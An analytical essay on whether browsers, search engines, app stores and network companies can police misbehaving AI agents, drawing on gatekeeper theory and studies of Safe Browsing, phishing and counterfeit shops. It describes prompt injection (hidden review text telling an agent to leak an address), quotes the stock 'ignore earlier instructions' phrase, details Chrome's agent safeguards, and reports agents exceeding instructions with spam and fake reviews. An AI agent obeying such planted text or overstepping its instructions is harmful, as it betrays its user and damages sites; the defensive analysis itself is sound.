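# Search engines, browsers and other gatekeepers as enforcers against misbehaving AI agents

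## What gatekeepers and misbehaving agents are

Private companies do much of the policing of the web. Browsers, search engines, app stores, card networks and the companies that carry traffic to websites turn away fraudulent or dangerous businesses, mostly without a court or a regulator. A gatekeeper is a private company that can stop misconduct by refusing a service others need. AI agents are a newer problem. An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or posting, toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. Some agents do damage on the sites they visit, and it is an open question whether gatekeepers' existing methods work on them.

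An attacker can break into a small online shop through a weak password or outdated software and plant malicious code. Within hours, customers' browsers can show a red full-page warning instead of the shop, and Google's search results can label it "this site may harm your computer". Google (2016) reported that many owners of such sites have no idea that anything is wrong. *Remedying web hijacking* covers 760,935 hijackings that Google's systems identified between July 2014 and June 2015. Each one triggered some combination of a browser warning, a search warning and an email to the site's owner.

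No comparable system protects a shop whose own code is clean from an agent that abuses it, for example by testing stolen card numbers at the checkout or reserving stock that nobody means to buy. The shop can block the agent from its own site, and it can use lists of suspicious network addresses and filters that sort people from programs. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) also describes a control from the network company Cloudflare that lets a site act against one abusive user of a shared agent. None of these flags a misbehaving agent across shops the way the red warning flags a hacked site across browsers. According to *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (Gazetteer SF, 2026), businesses such as eBay are piecing together their own policies, and some users are already getting round them.

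### Why private companies enforce at all

The internet let individuals do substantial harm at a distance without being readily identified, let alone punished. Regulators responded by putting pressure on the companies that carry, host or index what those individuals put online, because those companies are easier to reach. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) traces that shift through two decades of American law. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) points out that gatekeepers usually gain nothing from the misconduct. They often have better information or more resources for stopping it than a government has. Many also have a commercial motive to stop it, since a browser that regularly exposes its users to theft will presumably lose them.

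The law has at times discouraged this kind of policing. In 1991 an American court treated the online service CompuServe as a mere distributor of a newsletter on its system, and CompuServe escaped liability for defamation. Four years later another court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard for publishers, because Prodigy had undertaken to screen out objectionable posts. That ruling gave companies a reason to screen less, as the court more or less conceded. Congress overrode it in 1996 with a statute that, according to Laidlaw, shields a provider both when it fails to act on unlawful content and when it restricts access to content. Europe instead requires a host to take material down after notice.

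The standard theory of all this predates the web. The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit nor profit from misconduct but could prevent it. His answer concerned what he called gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He had lawyers and accountants in mind, whose clients need a signature or an audit before they can defraud anyone. Zittrain quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such a duty made sense:

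1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Private companies have too little incentive of their own to police it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

These four conditions serve as the test from here on, with one adjustment. Kraakman was asking when to compel a gatekeeper, whereas browser makers issue their warnings voluntarily. Weak private incentives are a reason for the law to step in, but a voluntary scheme needs strong ones. Where a company already has good reason to police, the law can leave it alone. Both compelled and voluntary gatekeepers must be reliable and able to detect misconduct affordably, since neither is useful if wrongdoers can avoid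 it. Reliability depends largely on whether the gatekeeper controls a chokepoint, a service with so few substitutes that losing it seriously hampers an activity.

Kraakman also considered the burdens that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties. Laidlaw goes further and objects that the traditional theory treats the people a gatekeeper excludes only as sources of misconduct, with little attention to their rights, while the gatekeeper has none of an official's public-law duties. This objection is strong in the case of agents, because a customer with every right to shop may be using the blocked agent, and thousands more may be using the same agent service.

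### What each gatekeeper sees and can refuse

Kraakman distinguished several roles. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities. A bouncer refuses to deal with parties who look bad on some simple measure. A chaperone has a long, close relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. Most of the web's gatekeepers are bouncers, and what they can do depends on which point of access they control.

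| Gatekeeper | What it sees | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The address a person is about to open, and the files on offer there | A visit without a warning |
| Search engine | Copies of public pages, and the links between them | A high place in the results, or any place |
| App store | The program a company submits, and the account that submits it | A listing, and updates to the program |
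| Card network | Payments, and the merchant and bank behind each one | Card payments to a merchant, by way of the merchant's bank |
| Content delivery network | Each request to the sites it serves, with its network address and timing | Passage to those sites |

A content delivery network is a company, such as Cloudflare, that stands between websites and their visitors, keeps copies of pages close to the visitors and filters the traffic. It differs from the other four gatekeepers in the table, which mainly watch businesses that stay in one place and want customers. Mann's *The promise of Internet intermediary liability* applied gatekeeper theory to payment companies, internet providers and auction sites. The misconduct it covered included trafficking in counterfeit goods and internet gambling, both of which need a seller that buyers can find. An agent's purchase appears to a card network as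 a cardholder paying a merchant.

Content delivery networks screen website visitors. For years, this meant blocking obviously malicious bots, such as mass price scrapers, and admitting those that index sites for search engines. Lee's *The age of agents* describes how Cloudflare vetted helpful bots that were open about who they were. Lee explains that agents upset this arrangement because a bot used to take direction from its owner, but may now take it from any member of the public. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* therefore argues for judging visitors by their continuing behaviour instead of by a single check on arrival. However, a content delivery network can refuse an agent only at its own customers' sites.

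Browser makers may be better placed to stop misbehaving agents than the table suggests. Some agents run as plug-ins in the user's browser, and a browser maker that controls the plug-in store can remove them.

The table omits the best-informed candidate, the company that hosts an agent on its own servers. It can see the agent's instructions, the steps it takes and the account behind them, which makes the company a natural chaperone. Zittrain predicted in 2006 that, as central services disappeared from file-sharing networks, injured parties would ask software makers for programs that someone could recall or modify after users had obtained them. A hosted agent already fits that description, since its maker can change it overnight. But the company makes its money from the agent, so it is hardly the disinterested gatekeeper the theory describes.

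### Agents, developers and operators

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out a course of action in settings nobody has scripted in advance, for example by phoning a business or ordering goods online. Unlike a chatbot, an agent deals directly with the outside world, for instance with a flight-booking site. It can also work from a vague instruction, which a conventional program cannot. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes this difference as one between copilots, which produce content on request, and autopilots, which act. OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person would.

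Every agent has a developer and an operator. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent for a purpose and could be held responsible for it. When a shopper sends out Muse, an agent from Meta, Meta is the developer and the shopper is the operator. (In Cloudflare's papers, the "Operator" is usually the company that runs the agent as a service, and the shopper is the "User".) One company can be both developer and operator, as when a developer sends out its own agent to run a test.

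Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities, so a fine or a lawsuit has to target a person or a company. They also distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is the model set up for one user with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same product can behave quite differently and deserve different treatment. This is a problem for gatekeepers, which can recognise the product more easily than the instance.

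### Three kinds of misbehaviour

An agent may do harm because a criminal tells it to, in which case the agent is working as intended and the operator is at fault. Kolt gives automated cyberattacks and online fraud as examples. Automation appeals to criminals because it lets them work at scale. Chan and colleagues cite a person who used ordinary automation both to create music and to listen to it, and fraudulently collected more than $10 million in royalties from Spotify. Agents extend this kind of automation to frauds that used to need some human judgement at each step.

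An agent may also do harm because an outsider has hijacked it. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the outsider plants text in a page or message and the agent treats it as an instruction. A product review might contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any visiting agent to forward the shopper's address or buy a gift card. Researchers have found such text on live pages. In these cases the operator is a victim, like the owner of the hacked shop, because a stranger has used their property against other people.

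An agent can also exceed its instructions without anyone prompting it to, as several did in 2026. In an example Kolt borrows from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms are acceptable, or whether and how often the agent must come back for consent, so the agent could use fake reviews or spam that the user never wanted. Blame is harder to assign here. The operator may have been careless, but the developer built the system that chose the spam, and usually only the developer can correct the fault for every user at once.

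The three can look identical to the shop, which sees the same requests and the same failed checkout. Browser makers have mostly been able to ignore whether a shop is crooked or has been hacked, because visitors need protection from it either way. A gatekeeper can likewise ignore why an agent misbehaved if it only blocks the agent for an afternoon. It needs to know the cause before imposing a lasting ban, because banning the operator of a hijacked agent punishes the victim and leaves the attacker's page up.

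An agent can be unwelcome on a website without misbehaving. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) explains that websites turn agents away for security reasons, because they mistake them for scrapers, or simply by choice. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) complains that current law and terms of service give platforms and cloud security companies practically unlimited discretion to do this, and that few of these companies distinguish a malicious bot from an agent acting with its user's express authority. The paper advocates for consumers who want to use agents, but the distinction it draws is the right one for enforcement. An agent that compares prices for its user, for example, may annoy a shop without doing anything that deserves a sanction.

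### Policing a site and policing a visitor

The tools that work on a hacked shop work because the shop is a destination, with an address that customers, links and search results all point to. One entry on a blocklist, a shared list of addresses that software warns about or refuses to open, therefore affects everybody who tries to go there. A crook can move to a new address, but loses the traffic that made the old one valuable. A stable address also makes mistakes easier to fix, because the owner can clean up the site and ask for a review, an option that Google's *Safe Browsing FAQs* describe.

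An agent usually visits sites as a client, so it doesn't need an address of its own. It can connect from a cloud provider's servers, which it shares with many harmless programs, or through a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through ordinary home connections. It can easily switch from one address to another.

Sites have policed automated visitors before, with some success. According to Pattison and colleagues, until about 2024 they relied mainly on robots.txt and on signs that a visitor was automated. Robots.txt is a file in which a site states which automated visitors it will accept, and most scrapers respected it. The signs were the name a program gives for itself, the reputation of its network address, traces of a browser running without a screen, and request rates no human could manage. Sites could also sue, and in 2000 a court ordered an auction aggregator to stop crawling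 eBay, where its crawler made up about 1.5% of daily traffic. That case was about as easy as enforcement gets, because it involved a single crawler run by one identifiable company.

Agents that drive ordinary browsers make most of those signs less reliable. They can work in a browser where the user has already logged in, or use cookies that the user hands over, and they can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that exposed earlier bots. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) lists firewalls and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, as the existing tools against malicious agents, but software that solves CAPTCHAs is already in use. This creates two problems under Kraakman's test, since detection becomes more expensive and a wrongdoer who is refused can go elsewhere.

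Refusing every agent is indiscriminate, and it becomes less practical each year. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on Cloudflare's network is now automated, with agents the fastest-growing part. That figure includes search crawlers and every other kind of bot, and Cloudflare sells tools for managing them, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular. Cloudflare's broader argument doesn't depend on the figure. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argues that a shop could once block such an intermediary and ask customers to switch it off, but that this stops working once most visits come through one.

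The incentives are also uneven. Cloudflare says that nearly all of the 14 problems it lists fall on websites, from disputed purchases to articles that agents read without viewing ads. If that is roughly right, websites have the strongest reason to police agents but cannot see who sent them, while the company that can see this has much less reason to check. This is close to the gap in private incentives that Kraakman thought could justify a legal duty.

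Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn people, sites and other agents not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, just as browsers flag sites without an encrypted connection. They reason that agents do harm through their interactions, so restricting those interactions limits the harm. But the warning has to be tied to an identifier that stays the same between visits. When an agent runs in a customer's own logged-in browser, an online shop may see only the customer's home connection, cookies and account, so it can't block the agent by those details without also blocking the customer.

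## How browsers list, warn about and clear dangerous sites

The red warning page that browsers show in place of a hacked shop's website usually comes from Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous web addresses that browsers check before opening a page. Google launched it in 2005 to combat phishing, in which a fake page tricks people into giving away passwords or card details. According to Google, the list has covered malware since 2006. Since 2014 it has also covered "unwanted software", such as a supposedly helpful download that changes the browser's home page without asking.

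Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google's Safe Browsing list, while Microsoft's Edge uses a rival list, Defender SmartScreen. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) puts the four browsers' combined share at 93.3% of all browser use, so Google and Microsoft decide which sites nearly everyone gets warned about. Google also uses Safe Browsing data to label search results, flag links in Gmail and keep dangerous pages out of its ads.

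### Finding and listing a site

A public website has to respond to requests from anyone, so Google can inspect it at any time. *Remedying web hijacking* describes two Google systems that did this in 2014 and 2015. Safe Browsing looked for drive-by downloads, which infect a computer when its user simply opens a page. One established way to detect them is to open the page on a test machine and check whether it starts programs that no ordinary page would. Search Quality looked for scams and for hacked pages that secretly forward visitors elsewhere. In a typical week, Safe Browsing flagged about 5,800 newly hijacked sites and Search Quality flagged about 9,000.

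Both systems separated hacked sites from purely malicious ones by checking whether the site had previously carried legitimate content. Google's analysts reviewed random samples by hand and estimated that almost no sites were wrongly listed. They had no comparable estimate of how many hacked sites the systems missed.

Many phishing sites use cloaking to evade inspection. They show a harmless page or an error message to anything that looks like a security company's crawler, and the fake login form to everyone else. The site can tell visitors apart by network address, location or browser details. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes cloaking as the norm among modern phishing sites.

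### Looking up an address

Checking every address against Google's list raises two practical problems. If the browser sent each address to Google, Google would receive a complete record of what its users read. If Google sent every browser the full list, the download would be large and soon out of date. The standard solution, which Google's developer documentation sets out, is to store only a small piece of each entry:

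1. The browser rewrites the address in a standard form, so that trivial differences in spelling don't matter.
2. It makes shorter versions of the address by dropping parts of the site name and the path. This allows one entry on the list to cover a page, a folder or a whole site.
3. It runs each version through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 32-byte value called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one.
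4. It compares the first 4 bytes of each hash, the prefix, with the prefixes stored on the device. If none match, the page opens.
5. If one matches, the browser sends that prefix to Google, which returns every full hash on the list that starts with it. The browser shows a warning only if one of these is identical to its own.

A prefix match alone is weak evidence that an address is dangerous, because safe addresses sometimes share a prefix with a dangerous one. A four-byte (32-bit) prefix has 2³², or about 4.29 billion, possible values. If the list holds 4 million prefixes, the chance that a safe address's hash starts with one of them is 4,000,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296, or about 0.09%.

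That is the chance for each version of the address, and a page has several. A page in the sale folder of a shop might produce six: the page, the folder and the whole site, each with and without the shop's subdomain. The chance of at least one accidental match is then about 0.56%. Google's reference for programmers says that a browser should never need to send more than 30 prefixes for one address, and with 30 the chance is about 2.8%. The user doesn't notice an accidental match, because the full hashes differ and the browser only makes an extra request. Storing prefixes keeps the list to 16 megabytes, instead of the 128 that full hashes would need.

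A browser that relies on a stored list of dangerous sites will let through any site that Google has listed since the browser's last update. In the current version of the protocol, the browser can instead download a list of sites that are probably harmless, which Google calls the Global Cache, and ask Google about any address that isn't on it. Chrome made real-time checks part of its standard protection in 2024. Google forecast that the change would block 25% more phishing attempts, according to a statement quoted by cur.at. If the real-time check fails, Chrome goes back to the stored list of dangerous sites for a while, according to prog.world's *Real-time URL protection while preserving privacy*.

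Real-time checks send Google far more prefixes than before, and each request would normally reveal the user's network address. Chrome therefore encrypts each request so that only Google can read it, then sends it through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see the user's address but not the prefix, while Google receives the prefix without the address. This protects users only as long as the two companies don't combine that information.

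### How many people heed the warning

A warning is a mild sanction, at least in form. The browser covers the page and urges the user to leave, but the user can still continue. The warning's effect depends on how many people continue, and security researchers used to assume that most would. Laboratory studies in the 2000s had found that users dismissed warnings about faulty encryption certificates at rates from about 50% to 100%.

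In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt measured how real users responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox over about two months, using data from people who had agreed to share it. Most of the warnings concerned certificates, but about 8.7 million concerned malware or phishing. Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of the malware warnings and 9.1% of the phishing warnings, while Chrome users clicked through 23.2% and 18.0%. At least three-quarters of malware and phishing warnings therefore kept the user off the page, which is a heavy loss for a business that depends on visitors.

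People don't obey every warning a browser shows. In Akhawe and Felt's study, Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of certificate warnings. Their click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week, while the rate for Firefox users hardly changed. Akhawe and Felt suspected a difference in design was the cause. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a listed address, Chrome covered the whole site with a warning, whereas Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Chrome users may not have believed that a site they trusted was dangerous.

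These figures are thirteen years old, and people who volunteer their data may be less cautious than average. They are still good evidence that a warning can work without an outright ban, as long as the warning is rarely wrong.

### Telling the owner and clearing the site

Owners of hacked sites often learn about the problem from a browser warning. *Remedying web hijacking* cites a survey of more than 600 people whose sites had been hacked. Nearly half found out when their browser warned them against visiting their own site, and only 6% through their own monitoring. Safe Browsing also emails the administrator listed in the domain's public registration record. Site owners who have signed up for Search Console, a free Google tool, can get a direct alert with examples of the infected pages and advice on cleaning them.

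The direct alert made the largest difference:

| What Google did | Share of sites that recovered |
|---|---|
| Search label only | 43.4% |
| Browser warning, search label and email to the registered address | 54.6% |
| Search label and Search Console alert | 76.8% |
| Browser warning, search label, email and Search Console alert | 82.4% |

The study had no true control group, because Google gave every hijacked site at least one kind of notice. Owners who sign up for Search Console might also be more competent than other owners. The researchers could test this because some hijackings of registered sites never triggered an alert. Among sites with browser warnings, 28.4% of registered owners who got no alert had cleaned up after two weeks, against 24.3% of owners who had never registered. That gap of about four points is small compared with the 15 to 20 points that the researchers attribute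 to the alert. The comparison between browser warnings and search labels is less reliable, because the two groups had suffered different kinds of hijacking and the emails may explain part of the difference.

Alerts also made recovery faster. Among owners who cleaned up a site with a browser warning and asked Google for a review, half of those who got an alert had finished within three days, compared with eight days for those who didn't get one. Most of these owners evidently wanted to fix their sites and needed to know what was wrong.

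An owner who has removed the malicious code can ask for a review. Otherwise the warning stays until a routine scan finds the site clean, and at the time of the study Safe Browsing scans were 14 days apart. Safe Browsing reviews were automated, while human analysts handled reviews for Search Quality. About 86% of the Safe Browsing sites that eventually passed a review did so on the first attempt.

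Recovery was often incomplete, however. Attackers hijacked 12% of the sites again within 30 days, which suggests that many owners had deleted the malicious code without fixing the weakness that let it in. One owner told Google that the site's daily and weekly backups were also infected, and eventually rebuilt the site from scratch. About 40% of all the hijacked sites were still infected when the study ended, and half of those had been infected for at least four months.

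If nothing limited quick reviews, a dishonest owner could clean a page for the inspection, get the warning lifted and put the harmful content back the same evening. Google therefore has a rule for "Repeat Offenders", sites that alternate between safe and dangerous behaviour. It notifies the owner by email and accepts no review request for 30 days, during which the ordinary warning stays in place. For a phishing site, which needs to find its victims within a day or so, a 30-day warning is effectively permanent.

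### How quickly and how completely the list works

Older evidence on whether warnings reach victims in time is discouraging. Many phishing pages load logos or scripts directly from the company they imitate, so each victim's browser leaves a trace in that company's records. Oest and colleagues used these traces at one large financial company to follow 404,628 phishing addresses for a year from October 2018.

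The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Security companies or other defenders detected it almost nine hours after the first victim arrived. By then the page had received 62.73% of the visitors whose accounts criminals later broke into or used for fraud. Browser warnings took about another seven hours to reach their full effect, but they cut an attack's effectiveness by more than half within two hours of detection and by more than 90% after seven hours.

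The data came from a single company and covered about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated it, so the averages may not hold for other targets. Still, the breakdown shows that real-time lookup can shorten the delay between Google listing a page and the browser warning users, though it does much less to shorten the nine hours before anyone notices the page.

Coverage was also poor in 2022, when the British consumer group Which? tested 800 newly discovered phishing sites and Chrome blocked 28% of them on Windows and 25% on a Mac, according to The Star's *Research* (2022). The newest measurement is broader and used ReDence, an AI agent that Kaur and colleagues built to investigate suspicious sites by clicking through them, filling in forms with invented details and checking the sites' claims elsewhere on the web. From 1 to 28 October 2026, the researchers ran it on a public feed of newly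 certified domains. It examined 552,809 live sites, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams.

Whenever ReDence found a scam, an automated copy of Chrome opened the site and kept returning for up to seven days. The researchers had turned on Enhanced protection, an optional setting that adds checks for threats Google hasn't met before. Chrome warned about 16.3% of the sites at first and 33.0% within the week, even though the researchers had reported every one of them to Google immediately. Edge did about the same, with 15.2% and 31.3%. Coverage depended heavily on the type of scam:

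| Type of scam | Chrome warned at discovery | Chrome warned within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a bank or card company | 44.1% | 69.8% |
| Fake technical support | 34.2% | 58.4% |
| Investment | 13.3% | 29.0% |
| Online purchase | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| Home improvement | 4.8% | 12.0% |

These percentages count sites, and the percentages for victims could be quite different. A scam site that nobody has visited yet counts as much as one with thousands of visitors, and in Oest and colleagues' data the largest tenth of attacks drew 89% of the victims. The sample also leaves out any scam that ReDence did not detect. The percentages therefore don't show that Safe Browsing protects only one potential victim in six.

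At discovery, Chrome caught 44.1% of the sites that tried to steal login details and 7.9% of other scam sites. A fake bank login page is recognizable because it asks for a bank's password at an address that doesn't belong to the bank. A fraudulent shop can look like any other shop until the goods fail to arrive. Kaur and colleagues argue that catching such sites requires investigating several pages and outside sources, which a quick automated check does not do. An agent that reserves stock it will never buy is similarly hard to detect, because each of its requests looks normal.

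### Protecting agents from pages that hijack them

An agent browsing for someone can run into the same phishing and malware pages as a person. If it works inside Chrome or Edge, the existing lists protect it too. An agent that fetches pages with its own program is unprotected unless its developer has it check the lists. Agents also face prompt injection, and an obvious response would be to add pages that contain it to the lists.

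Eric Lawrence, who works on SmartScreen, writes in text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* that browsers should block agents from known bad sites, and already do, but that this is "wildly insufficient". The number of bad sites grows constantly, and he thinks it very unlikely that SmartScreen would even recognise a site that attacks agents. Allowing agents to visit only reputable sites wouldn't solve the problem either, because those sites carry comments, advertisements and other text from strangers. If a customer plants an instruction in a review on a large shop's site, blocklisting the whole shop would be absurd, and blocklisting the single page would do little if the review also appears on others.

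In April 2026 Google reported on a search of the public web for text that gives instructions to AI systems. It used Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2 to 3 billion pages each month. Software first picked out pages with typical phrases, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Google's Gemini model then judged what the text was for and whether it looked out of place on the page. Finally, people checked the results.

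The first stage alone would have made a poor blocklist, because most of the pages it found were harmless. Many were research papers or security articles that quoted an injection to explain it. A system that lists dangerous pages has to distinguish these quotations from attacks, which it cannot do by matching words.

Much of what remained was not criminal. Some pages hid jokes, including one that told visiting agents to tweet like a baby bird, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Others carried instructions meant to make AI systems recommend a business or stay away altogether. One page lured agents to a second page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources. Such traps are awkward for a gatekeeper because a site owner who sets one for unwanted agents may see it as self-defence.

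Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and some commands that would delete the files on a user's computer. It considered them crude and unlikely to work, and attributed most to individuals who were experimenting or playing pranks. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so this could be growth from a very low level. The archive also omits most social media, where strangers write nearly all the text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Together, the findings show a real but immature threat as of early 2026.

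### The safeguards in Chrome's own agent

Since a list can't catch every dangerous site, a browser maker can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google designed Chrome's agent on this principle. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a review on the shop's page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's address to another site. Several safeguards would have to fail before the agent could send it.

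While the main model plans the agent's steps, a classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injection. It can stop an action if it flags the page as an attempt to manipulate the agent. Safe Browsing's ordinary checks also run. Parker concedes that the classifier will not flag everything.

If the hidden text gets through, Google's Agent Origin Sets still limit where the agent can go. An origin is roughly one website, as the browser identifies it. For each task, the full design allows the agent to read from some origins and to click or type on others. The first version tracked only the origins where the agent could click or type. When the agent tries to open an origin that is not yet on its list, a separate check decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The attacker's site is not relevant to buying a T-shirt. Chrome also allows the model to write only known public addresses,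 so the model can't make up an address that contains the user's private data.

Each proposed action also goes to a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action and no raw text from the web, so the hidden instruction can't reach it directly. But this isolation leaves the critic with less information about the situation than the planning model has.

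The agent asks the user before it opens a banking or medical site and before it signs in with a stored password. It is also supposed to ask before it pays for anything or sends a message, although Parker says only that it "will try to pause" in these cases. The user can watch a log of its steps and stop it at any time.

Google tests the whole system with automated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. Parker publishes no figures on how many attacks still succeed, so the system's performance is harder to assess than its design. The design's main strength is that, unlike Safe Browsing, the limits on origins work even when nobody has recognised the attack.

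### Why this does not stop an agent that is the offender

All of these measures protect the person using the browser, even if that person is a criminal who has sent an agent to test stolen card numbers at a shop's checkout. The shop's address is not on any list of dangerous sites, and shouldn't be. The origin limits let the agent use the shop because it is relevant to the task. The User Alignment Critic compares each action with what the user wants, which in this case is to test the cards. If Chrome asks for confirmation before a payment, the criminal confirms it. The agent's model might refuse the task if its developer trained it to, but the criminal can choose another model or a browser without any of these checks.

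Safe Browsing meets Kraakman's conditions fairly well as a voluntary scheme because the potential victims are the browser maker's own customers. When the agent is the offender, the victims have no relationship with the browser maker, so Google has a weaker commercial reason to protect a shop from Chrome's users than to protect the users themselves.

It would be easy to reverse the lookup so that websites check agents. A shop could hash an agent's identifier and check it against a shared list, just as a browser now checks the shop's address. Whoever runs the list could also notify the agent's operator, review the agent once the fault is fixed, and make repeat offenders wait longer. Evidence on hacked sites suggests that notifying operators would be worthwhile even without blocking their agents.

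But the listing stage has no equivalent for AI agents, because an agent has no page to open and each shop sees only its own part of what the agent does. Google can open a suspicious page as often as it wants, and even a cloaked page has to show its true content to victims.

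## How search engines demote and app stores remove

A browser warning stops people who are about to open a dangerous page, but a search engine can act earlier by making the page hard to find. Search engines target spam, which Google defines as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into ranking a page highly. These techniques are often legal. A shop that buys links from other sites to look popular breaks Google's rules even if it sells exactly what it advertises.

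### How Google penalises a site

Google's software handles most spam without human help. It looks for known tricks, then either demotes the offending pages in search results or leaves them out. Site owners often have to infer this from a fall in traffic. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, advises owners whose rankings have dropped without a notice from Google to check their pages for violations.

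A human reviewer at Google can also impose a penalty, called a manual action, that lowers or removes some or all of a site's pages in search results. Unlike a Safe Browsing warning, the penalty is usually invisible to searchers, according to Google's *Manual actions report*. The site's owner gets a notice in Search Console that gives the reason and the part of the site affected. The search journalist Barry Schwartz reported that Google penalised about 500 sites an hour by hand in 2015, or more than 4 million in a year.

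The heaviest penalty is to remove a page from the index, the stored copy of the web from which Google draws its results. A removed page can't appear even when someone searches for its exact name, as a demoted page still may. Anyone who has the address can still open either page.

Penalties also differ in breadth. If strangers fill a site's forum with spam, Google generally penalises only the pages that contain it. But if a large share of the sites on a free hosting service are spam, Google may penalise the whole service, including customers who have done nothing wrong.

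Suppose the owner of a travel site uses AI to publish 10,000 near-identical hotel pages, in order to catch as many searches as possible. If a reviewer penalises the site, the case goes like this:

1. A notice appears in Search Console under "Major spam problems", a category that includes mass-produced pages.
2. The owner deletes or rewrites the pages. Google gives no partial credit for a partial clean-up, so every affected page has to comply.
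3. The owner makes sure that Google's crawler, the program that copies pages for the index, can open them without a login.
4. The owner files a reconsideration request, which explains the exact problem, describes the repairs and documents the result.
5. Google confirms receipt by email and usually takes several days or weeks to decide. It asks owners not to file again in the meantime.
6. If the site now complies, Google lifts the penalty.

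Google's *Reconsideration requests* limits these requests to manual actions and security notices. If Google's software demoted a site, the owner can only fix the pages and wait.

The penalty applies to the site rather than the person responsible, so someone who buys a penalised site has to clean it up and mention the purchase when asking for the penalty to be lifted. A spammer can abandon the site and start another.

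### What happened to the counterfeit sellers

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a penalty hurts a criminal business, because criminals don't publish their sales. Wang, Der and colleagues found a way to estimate those sales in *Search + Seizure* (2014). From November 2013 to July 2014, they followed 52 campaigns that used Google's results to sell counterfeit luxury goods. Every day they searched for 100 terms, such as "cheap beats by dre", for each of 16 brands or product types and examined the top 100 results. These led to 7,484 counterfeit shops. For the five most heavily targeted brands and product types, the share of top 100 results leading to such shops peaked at between 31% and 42%.

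The sellers usually tried to rank cloaked pages called doorways rather than the shops themselves. A doorway showed Google's crawler text full of search terms and sent shoppers on to the shop. Most doorways were on hacked sites, whose good reputation with Google helped the doorways rank. The largest campaign, which the researchers named KEY, had 1,980 doorways and 97 shops.

The researchers estimated sales from order numbers, which each shop assigned in sequence. They started an order, noted its number, abandoned it at the payment page and started another a week later. If the first number was 500 and the second was 570, other customers had started at most 69 orders in between. This count overstates sales, since some of those customers also gave up before paying, but it shows whether business is rising or falling.

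Orders rose and fell with a campaign's visibility in search. In mid-December 2013 most of KEY's doorways dropped out of the top 100 results, and about half of those that remained carried Google's label "This site may be hacked". Orders fell soon afterwards, and later the shops stopped processing them. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether orders fell because Google had demoted the doorways, the labels had put shoppers off, or KEY had stopped manipulating the results. The episode is therefore good evidence that losing search traffic ruins such a business, but weaker evidence that Google's penalties caused the loss.

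Mild demotion seems to have achieved little. For most of March 2014, a campaign called Moonkis had almost no doorways in the top 10 results but hundreds in the top 100, and orders at its shops stayed high. Shoppers looking for cheap handbags were evidently willing to go past the first page of results.

Google labelled only 2.5% of the search results that led to counterfeit shops as "hacked", and the doorways had been active for an average of 13 to 32 days before the label appeared. Coverage was low partly because Google labelled only a hacked site's home page, while the doorway was often a page deeper in the site. Labelling those pages too would have covered about 50% more results.

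Brand owners could ask a court to let them seize a shop's domain name, after which visitors saw a legal notice instead of the shop. Two firms working for the brands seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but the researchers saw seizures at only 290 of the shops in their data, or 3.9%. These shops had typically been in the search results for seven to ten weeks before the seizure. The legal process cost 50 to 100 times as much as a new domain, which cost a few dollars.

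Seizure also did little lasting damage, because sellers still controlled the doorways and could point them at a new shop. They did so for 187 of the 290 seized shops, taking an average of 7 days when one firm had made the seizure and 15 days when the other had. When a brand's lawyers seized a fake British Abercrombie shop on 9 February 2014, the shop's orders dropped at once, but the campaign had a replacement running within 24 hours and its other shops carried on as before.

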